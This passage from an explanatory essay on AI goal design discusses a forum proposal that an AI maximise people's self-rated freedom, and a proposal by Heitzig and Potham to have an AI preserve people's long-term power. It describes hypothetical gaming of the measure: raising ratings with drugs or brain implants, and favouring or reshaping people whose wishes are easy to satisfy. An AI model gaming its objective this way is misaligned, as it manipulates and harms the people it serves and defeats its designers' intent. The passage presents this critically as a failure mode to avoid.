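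A forum post called *Freedom Is All We Need* goes further and makes freedom the AI's only aim. The AI would maximise how free people feel, perhaps by asking everyone from time to time to rate this on a scale of 1 to 10. The post acknowledges that drugs or brain implants might raise the ratings more easily than real freedom would, and proposes that the AI always answer questions truthfully so that people could find out if this was happening. One commenter pointed out that people's freedoms conflict, and that someone may demand something and later complain about its consequences. An AI trying to maximise the ratings could achieve more with the same resources by serving people whose wishes are consistent and easy to satisfy, so it would have a reason to favour them or to make other people more like them.

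Requiring an AI to preserve people's choices, rather than maximise them, would avoid some of these problems. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could pursue some other goal on condition that people's long-term power never fell below its starting level. Such an AI would have no reason to keep Ruth undecided between careers, because it wouldn't get credit for options beyond the minimum. They acknowledge that the condition might be impossible to meet. People lose abilities as they age, for example, and an AI that couldn't prevent this might have no permissible policy at all. Builders could set a lower minimum, but would then have to decide how much power each person was entitled to and which of that person's possible goals counted towards it.
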